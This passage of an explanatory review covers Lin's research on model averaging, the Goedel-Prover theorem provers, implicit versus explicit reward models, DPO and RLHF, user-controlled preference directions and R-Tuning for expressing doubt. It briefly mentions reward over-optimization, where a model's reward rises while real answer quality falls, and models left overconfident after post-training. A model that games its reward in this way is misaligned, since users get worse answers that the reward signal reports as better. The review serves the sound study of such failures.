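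The layer experiment fits the prediction, since averaging only the input block raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. But the team did not measure which features the two models used or how many they shared. RLHF starts from θ0 and adjusts it, so the two models' lowest layers probably share most of their features, and the benefit in the proposition is smallest in that case. The proposition also doesn't account for the drop in reward when all the layers of a real model were averaged, because it has the averaged model never doing worse than either original at that original's own task.

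### Other explanations

Researchers had earlier offered two explanations for the same successes. Junbum Cha and colleagues proposed in 2021 that averaging moves a model into a flatter region of the error landscape, where small changes in the weights or the data raise the error less. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues objected in 2022 that the mathematical bound behind this idea is too loose and that flatness does not explain many experimental results. They argued instead that averaging reduces variance, the part of a model's error that comes from randomness in its training, because these errors partly cancel when they differ between models.

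Lin and colleagues reply that the variance explanation covers only one component of the error and does not distinguish averaging weights from averaging outputs. The second objection is fair. But the variance explanation also fits the colored-patch results, because networks that have all learned the same cue make the same mistakes, which averaging cannot cancel. The two explanations may largely describe the same thing, with spurious features as one source of the variance.

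In language models, averaging may help for a simpler reason. If most of the benefit of RLHF comes early on the path from θ0 to θ and most of the forgetting comes late, a model partway along will offer a good trade-off even without feature diversity. The Gemma-3-12B results partly fit this explanation, since the score on hard math rose by 26.7 points over the first half of the path and 12.8 over the second. But diminishing returns cannot explain why a mixture would beat both of the models it was made from, as the half-and-half Gemma model did on knowledge questions. Results like that one and the input-block experiment are the best reason to think that averaging combines abilities as well as trading them off.

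### Goedel-Prover

At Princeton, Lin used averaging for a different purpose, in language models that prove theorems. The user states a theorem in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and the model writes a proof in the same language. Lean's compiler accepts the proof only if every step follows. Because the check is automatic, a model can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed. Researchers therefore report pass@N, the share of problems solved in at least one of N attempts.

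The first Goedel-Prover, from early 2025, wrote each proof in a single pass. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 57.6% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a set drawn from high-school competitions. Increasing this to 3,200 attempts raised the score only to 62.7%. One weakness was the training data, which consisted largely of ordinary math problems that a model had translated into Lean. People checked a sample of the unsolved training problems and found that over 80% were mistranslated.

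In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) first trained a better translator, which got 228 of 300 test problems right, compared with 161 for an existing one. They then trained provers with 8 and 32 billion weights by expert iteration, in which the model attempts a large set of problems, the compiler identifies the valid proofs, and the team fine-tunes the model on them. After that, they trained the provers with reinforcement learning.

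The second version can also correct a failed proof, using the compiler's error messages and its own earlier attempt. Two rounds of correction added about two points on MiniF2F. On PutnamBench, a set of 644 problems from a college competition, they raised the number solved in 32 attempts from 43 to 57. Performance fell markedly without the error messages. With up to five rounds and room for longer reasoning, the 32B model reached 92.7% on MiniF2F in 32 attempts, slightly more than it reached in 8,192 attempts without correction.

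A model learns little from problems that are too hard or too easy, so the team generated new ones of graded difficulty in two ways. The first uses failed proofs, which may still contain sensible intermediate steps. A Lean command extracts the unproved steps as separate, usually easier, problems. Some of these statements are false, so the team also added the negation of each one. In the second method, another language model writes easier variants of unsolved problems and harder variants of solved ones, and the translator turns them into Lean.

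### Averaging to keep proofs varied

Late in training, pass@1 kept rising while pass@32 fell. Training that rewards whatever already works can cause this. For example, a model that solves each of two problems on 10% of its attempts scores 10% at pass@1 and about 97% at pass@32. If training pushes it to always solve one problem and never solve the other, it scores 50% on both measures.

Lin and colleagues responded by averaging the trained model with the one it had started from, using the same formula as in the alignment-tax paper. They did this after fine-tuning, started reinforcement learning from the result, and averaged again at the end. They also varied the averaging ratio for models saved after 60, 80 and 90 steps of reinforcement learning. As the base model's share increased, pass@1 fell, while pass@32 first rose and then fell. The effect was stronger with self-correction.

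They tried ratios from 0.6 to 0.9, but they are inconsistent about which model's share the ratio measures. In one sentence, α is the base model's share, while in another, a lower α means more of the base model. Their formula supports the second reading, in which the trained model made up 60–90% of the mixture. They also do not say how much averaging contributed to the final scores.

They cite Lin's earlier work as evidence that averaging increases the diversity of features, but pass@32 measures the diversity of outputs. An image classifier can rely on dozens of cues and still give one fixed answer to each picture, and sampling more randomly makes a language model's answers more varied without changing its features. Averaging may have restored varied proofs simply by bringing back some of the base model's less concentrated probabilities. The result shows that averaging is useful for theorem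 proving, but it does little to test the theory about spurious features.

### Scores, and the state of theorem proving

These were the main results when the team released the second version in July and August 2025:

| Model | MiniF2F, pass@32 | PutnamBench problems solved (attempts per problem) |
|---|---|---|
| First Goedel-Prover | 57.6% | 7 (512) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | 82.4% | 47 (1,024) |
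| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 84.6% | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 88.1% | 43 (32) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B, with self-correction | 90.4% | 86 (184) |

The 8B model beat a DeepSeek model about 80 times its size on MiniF2F, and the 32B model ranked first among open models on PutnamBench. The 32B model was still well behind the best closed system at the time, ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which had solved 331 of the PutnamBench problems, probably with far more computing power.

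Others soon built on the open models. *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) describes a system that first tries to prove a theorem with Goedel-Prover-V2. If that fails, a general-purpose model breaks the theorem into smaller statements, and the system tries to prove each of those in the same way. Davis reports that Apple's Hilbert, which also breaks theorems down, reached 99.2% on MiniF2F and 70.0% on PutnamBench. MiniF2F therefore has little room left to measure progress. The most advanced work has since moved from competition problems to open research questions, for which AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs.

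## Reward models, user preferences and admitting ignorance

A theorem prover gets reliable feedback because the Lean compiler checks every proof. No similar check exists for a summary or a letter, so RLHF relies on a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. These predictions are least reliable for answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. RLHF keeps producing such answers because it keeps changing the language model. Lin's work on reward models is therefore again about distribution shift.

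### The reward inside a DPO model

DPO seems to do without a reward model, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that it contains one. Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x, π the model in training and π_ref the starting model. The derivation takes three steps:

1. RLHF seeks the model π with the highest average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref.
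2. The solution is π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.
3. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward. With β = 0.1, an answer that training made 20 times as likely has a reward of 0.30, and one that it made half as likely has a reward of −0.07. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns a difference in reward into a probability, then predicts that people prefer the first answer 59% of the time. DPO adjusts π until such predictions fit the recorded preferences.

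An explicit reward model can start from the same language model as an implicit one and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. It differs only in having an extra layer that turns the network's internal representation of the whole answer into a score. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the implicit form can express any reward function, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. With limited data, though, an implicit model may still learn a worse reward function than an explicit one.

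### Explicit and implicit rewards on unfamiliar data

During an internship at Apple, Lin compared the two kinds of reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds on one preference dataset at a time, using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They then tested how often each reward model gave the preferred answer the higher score, on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets.

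The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons on familiar data, nearly a tie, and over 90% on the other datasets. Across five out-of-distribution settings, the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. Its accuracy on familiar data did not predict this drop. For example, when Gemma-7B was trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments of chatbot answers, the implicit model was ahead on held-out pairs (75.3% against 71.7%) but behind on the other datasets (66.3% against 68.3%).

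The average gap on unfamiliar data was 3.7 points for Gemma-2B and 1.4 for Gemma-7B, so it may shrink as models grow. But it was 3.2 points for Mistral-7B, and the team tested no larger models. The implicit version sometimes did better than the explicit one. After training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots, the implicit version of Gemma-2B scored 60.1% on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, while the explicit version scored 56.3%. With the other two training sets, the implicit version lost by six or seven points.

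To see whether the difference matters for alignment, Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B further. In each round the model wrote eight answers to every prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on that pair. These are the win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length:

| Reward model | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
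| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The explicit reward added nearly four points to ordinary DPO, and the implicit reward added about one. The experiment used only one small model, and almost all of the gain came in the first round.

*RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, gave similar results. A DPO-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.4% as an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model from the same Llama family scored 64.7%, and the newer Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 70.0%. These models were trained on different data, so the implicit form may not account for the whole gap.

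### Why the implicit reward does worse

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested several explanations for why two models behave differently even though they share a network, a training set and a loss.

Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them. Earlier research had suggested that it must learn both, which would make its job harder. An implicit model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while making correct answers at most exp(δ/β) times as likely as before. If δ/β is 5, that factor is about 148, so a model that originally wrote the correct answer once in a trillion attempts would still almost never write it, even though it could recognize that answer every time.

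They checked this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but couldn't produce any valid routes.

Razin and colleagues also ruled out two technical differences as explanations for the gap by changing each feature. The implicit reward depends on the network's state at every word, while the explicit reward uses only the state at the end. The implicit reward also subtracts the starting model's log-probability.

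They support the explanation that implicit models depend too much on exact wording. Suppose training raises the reward of "Yes, I agree." An explicit model's reward for another answer rises if the network represents that answer as more like the preferred one than the rejected one. "That's my view too" should benefit, since the network represents meaning as well as wording. An implicit model can raise an answer's reward only by making its particular words more probable. Because probabilities add up to one, a higher probability for "Yes" leaves less for other ways to begin the reply, so the reward for a paraphrase can fall.

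In a simplified case, with one-word answers and fixed internal representations, they proved that an implicit model never does better than chance on words absent from its training data. They then trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement over disagreement, using four hand-written replies of each sort. Both models ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model was still perfect, but the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, so the implicit model was ranking almost all the paraphrases backwards.

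The effect was weaker but still present in realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion weights on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, or on RewardMATH, a set of math solutions. The table gives average accuracy:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
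| Chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | New math examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row is a problem for any simple claim that implicit rewards generalize worse, because the implicit model won by ten points when the subject changed from chat to math and code. Sensitivity to wording doesn't predict such a large win. Razin and colleagues leave it unexplained and conclude that other factors must also affect how reward models generalize.

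The first row also differs from the 2024 study, where Gemma-2B's implicit model was less than three points behind on new UltraFeedback examples. Razin and colleagues attribute their larger gap to wording as well, since new chat examples are similar in meaning to the old ones but use different words. The difference in wording does not explain why the gap was so much smaller in 2024.

### Are DPO and RLHF equivalent?

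A poor implicit reward would not matter much if DPO still produced the model that RLHF aims for. Rafailov and colleagues conclude from their derivation that it does, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that whether it does depends on the starting model.

Suppose the starting model gives the rejected answer 20 times the probability of the preferred one. RLHF changes the logarithm of this ratio by the difference in reward divided by β. If this change is 0.2, the average Yang and colleagues measured, the ideal RLHF model still gives the rejected answer 16 times the probability of the preferred one, because RLHF also penalizes moving away from the starting model. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the preference pairs they tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct were of this kind. They say that in such cases DPO and RLHF have different objectives,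 and DPO can get stuck at a model that has improved on its starting point but still gives the rejected answer a higher probability.

The claim about objectives is overstated. They acknowledge in their appendix that the algebra behind DPO also holds in these cases, and one equation there gives DPO the same ideal solution as RLHF. The divergence they describe arises because DPO's loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens. This happens whenever the data contain only one verdict per pair, regardless of which answer the starting model is more likely to give. If the data reflected how often people disagree, the loss would be lowest at a finite gap.

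Length may account for many of the pairs in the 45.5%, which also makes the figure less alarming. Long answers usually have lower total log-probabilities than short ones, however good they are.

Yang and colleagues make a better case with their experiments. They spoiled the starting model by training it on rejected answers, using 20% to 40% of the data. DPO then reached adjusted AlpacaEval win rates of only 15–17%, while their variant, which requires a larger gap between the two answers, reached 24–28%. With a normal starting model the two were much closer, at 26.6% and 25.1%. DPO seems to need a decent starting model, even if the equivalence holds in theory.

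The main argument for DPO is practical. Xiao, Wang and colleagues note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) that RLHF with PPO keeps four models in memory and DPO only two. They recommend DPO for well-defined tasks and limited budgets, and RLHF for open-ended tasks and complex reasoning. They also rate DPO's generalization as weak and RLHF's as strong, a contrast that is too blunt given the math and code result above.

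Implicit rewards can also score each step of an answer, because the log-ratio is a sum over words and can be split by step. This works even if the training data are labeled only for whether the whole answer was right. An explicit model that scores only finished answers does not provide these step scores. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) builds on this property of implicit rewards.

### Preserving what a reward model knows about language

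Explicit reward models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, but less of it. Razin and colleagues' analysis suggests that this is because such models generalize through their internal representations, so anything that damages the representations also damages the reward. Training can cause this damage. A reward model is usually made by replacing a language model's word-predicting layer with a scoring layer. Nothing in the training then requires the rest of the network to keep what it learned about language, and it may keep only what helps to rank the training pairs.

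*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), which Lin wrote with Rui Yang and others, proposes to keep both layers. The network learns to score answers while still generating text from the same internal representations, or hidden states. The total loss is the usual preference loss plus a text-generation loss, which keeps the hidden states from drifting too far toward the narrow ranking task. Lin and the co-authors report higher accuracy on several out-of-distribution tasks and less over-optimization, where a language model's reward keeps rising while the real quality of its answers falls.

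The idea resembles the remedies for the alignment tax, since both try to keep old abilities during new training. Here the old ability, writing text, matters only because it supports the new one, since a reward model doesn't need to write. Xiao and colleagues observe that researchers have hardly tried similar techniques on implicit rewards. They might not help, because an implicit reward model already generates text and its weakness is how it turns word probabilities into a score.

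### Letting users choose the trade-off

Even an accurate reward model is limited if it gives only one score, because people want different things, such as a thorough answer or just two sentences. A single reward averages over these differences, so everyone gets the same compromise.

Haoxiang Wang, Lin and colleagues addressed this in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, published at the ACL conference in 2024. Their method, directional preference alignment, uses a reward model that scores several qualities separately. The method represents a user's preference as a direction in the space of these scores, written as a list of weights whose squares add up to one. The overall reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

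Take two invented answers and two qualities, helpfulness and verbosity:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Reward for (1, 0) | Reward for (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Short | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

A user who cares only about helpfulness has the direction (1, 0) and gets the long answer. The direction (0.8, −0.6) also penalizes verbosity, so a user with that direction gets the short answer even though it is less helpful.

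Training uses rejection sampling, but the prompt includes the direction, and the model learns from an answer chosen by its reward in that direction. One model trained on many directions can serve all of them, and a user changes the trade-off by changing the numbers in the prompt. In experiments with Mistral-7B, this gave control over helpfulness and verbosity while performance remained competitive with DPO.

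With model averaging, the developer has to pick a ratio before releasing the model, whereas here the user chooses, within limits. The model can adjust only qualities that the reward model measures, and any errors in those scores carry over into its answers. A weighted sum also never selects some reasonable compromises. A medium-length answer with scores of 0.78 and 0.6 would lose to the long or the short answer at every setting that rewards helpfulness and penalizes verbosity. Few people know whether they want a verbosity weight of −0.6 or −0.3, so an application would probably have to offer something simpler, such as a slider.

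### Teaching a model to express doubt

Preference training can make answers more pleasing without making them true. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) studied instruction tuning, a source of false answers earlier in training. Lin was one of three joint first authors, and the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at NAACL 2024.

They argue that a language model learns nearly all its facts in pretraining, while instruction tuning mainly teaches it how to respond. If the tuning data contain questions whose answers the model never learned, it still has to produce an answer to each one. It learns to guess, and since no example ever expresses doubt, it doesn't learn to do that either. R-Tuning changes the data:

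1. Ask the pretrained model every training question and compare its answer with the correct one.
2. After the correct answer, add a question about whether the model is sure. The reply is "I am sure" if the model's own answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples.

The model gives its answer and then labels it sure or unsure, so an application can withhold the unsure answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this on models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. The tuned models were more accurate on the questions where they marked their answers sure than ordinary models were on all questions. This comparison favors the tuned models, because skipping hard questions raises any model's accuracy. The original pretrained model also did well on the questions the tuned model chose, which is better evidence that the tuned model could identify, to some extent,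 which questions it could answer correctly.

Average precision is a fairer measure because it covers every question. It ranks the answers by confidence and rewards a model for placing correct ones above wrong ones. With two right answers and two wrong ones, a model scores 100% if the right ones come first and about 42% if they come last. The table compares R-Tuning (first number) with ordinary instruction tuning (second number) on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam:

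| Test questions | 3B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, subjects seen in training | 93.2 / 92.9 | 93.6 / 93.3 | 94.4 / 94.0 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 69.4 / 68.4 | 74.6 / 78.1 | 77.3 / 64.1 |
| MMLU, subjects seen in training | 25.0 / 24.2 | 59.1 / 58.2 | 68.9 / 51.9 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 24.8 / 26.1 | 68.7 / 66.4 | 77.4 / 67.4 |

R-Tuning did better in ten of the twelve cases, but mostly by a point or less. The large gains are all in the 13B model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works better at scale. But the ordinary 13B model did worse than the ordinary 7B model on two of the four tests, which accounts for much of the difference. The scores have no error bars, so an unlucky training run could be responsible.

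The R-Tuning paper reports that its method made models better at declining to answer questions beyond their knowledge. The researchers also trained models on five datasets together and found that the advantage carried over to a sixth, HaluEval, which the models had not seen. They conclude that declining to answer is a general skill that models can transfer between tasks.

The method's main weakness is that one correct answer is poor evidence of knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, and the 3B model scored about 25%, no better than random guessing, so most of its "I am sure" labels must have rewarded lucky guesses. A variant of R-Tuning avoids this by asking each question ten times and measuring how much the answers vary. It labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure", and it generally achieved higher average precision. But it measures consistency, so a model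 that repeats the same mistake ten times counts as certain, and it labels half the questions "unsure" however much the model knows.

The labels can also go out of date during training. R-Tuning shows the model the correct answer even in examples marked "I am unsure", so the model may learn the fact and the doubt together. It could then express uncertainty about facts it has since learned. Too much uncertainty makes a model less useful, and accuracy on the questions it does answer would not reveal the problem.

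Developers still need a remedy like this, because post-training can leave models badly overconfident, as it did with Gemma-3. R-Tuning works at the instruction-tuning stage, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether models trained with it would still express doubt after RLHF, where a reward model may well give confident answers higher scores.
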